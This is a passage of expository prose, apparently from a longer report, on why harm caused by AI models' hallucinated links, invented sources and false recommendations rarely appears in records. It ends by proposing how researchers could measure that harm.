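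Fraud is also hard to trace to an assistant, because the victim may not remember where the link came from. If an assistant invents an address for a bank's login page and a criminal has registered it, a customer could enter a password there, lose money and report a phishing attack. Unless the customer remembers the link's source, the bank will record an ordinary phishing case. The rate of hallucinated URLs is a poor measure of how much money people lose, because an invented address that nobody has registered leads only to an error page.

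Libraries and archives suffer less harm when people ask for works that do not exist. A librarian may spend an hour on a request for an invented book, because checking every catalogue for a missing book takes much longer than finding a real one. The reader may then blame the library for a poor collection. A private company that finds invented sources in a consultant's report can settle the matter quietly by asking for a corrected version or a partial refund. Public bodies find this harder because outsiders can read many of their reports.

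Bad recommendations are the least likely to appear in any record. If Marta's streaming service recommends a dull film for a false reason, she loses an evening and has no cause to complain. She never learns which film she would have preferred. Someone who buys a car without the promised four-wheel drive loses much more, but may blame the dealer or the manufacturer. Unlike Wolf River, a small hotel that an assistant never recommends has no cancelled contracts to show a court, even if it loses as much business.

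Search companies could document some of this harm by letting users report an answer and keeping a copy of it with its sources. However, only people who noticed an error would report it. To find cases where the user missed the error, researchers could follow up a random sample of people who had asked about a medicine or an expensive purchase, check the answers they received, and ask what they did next.
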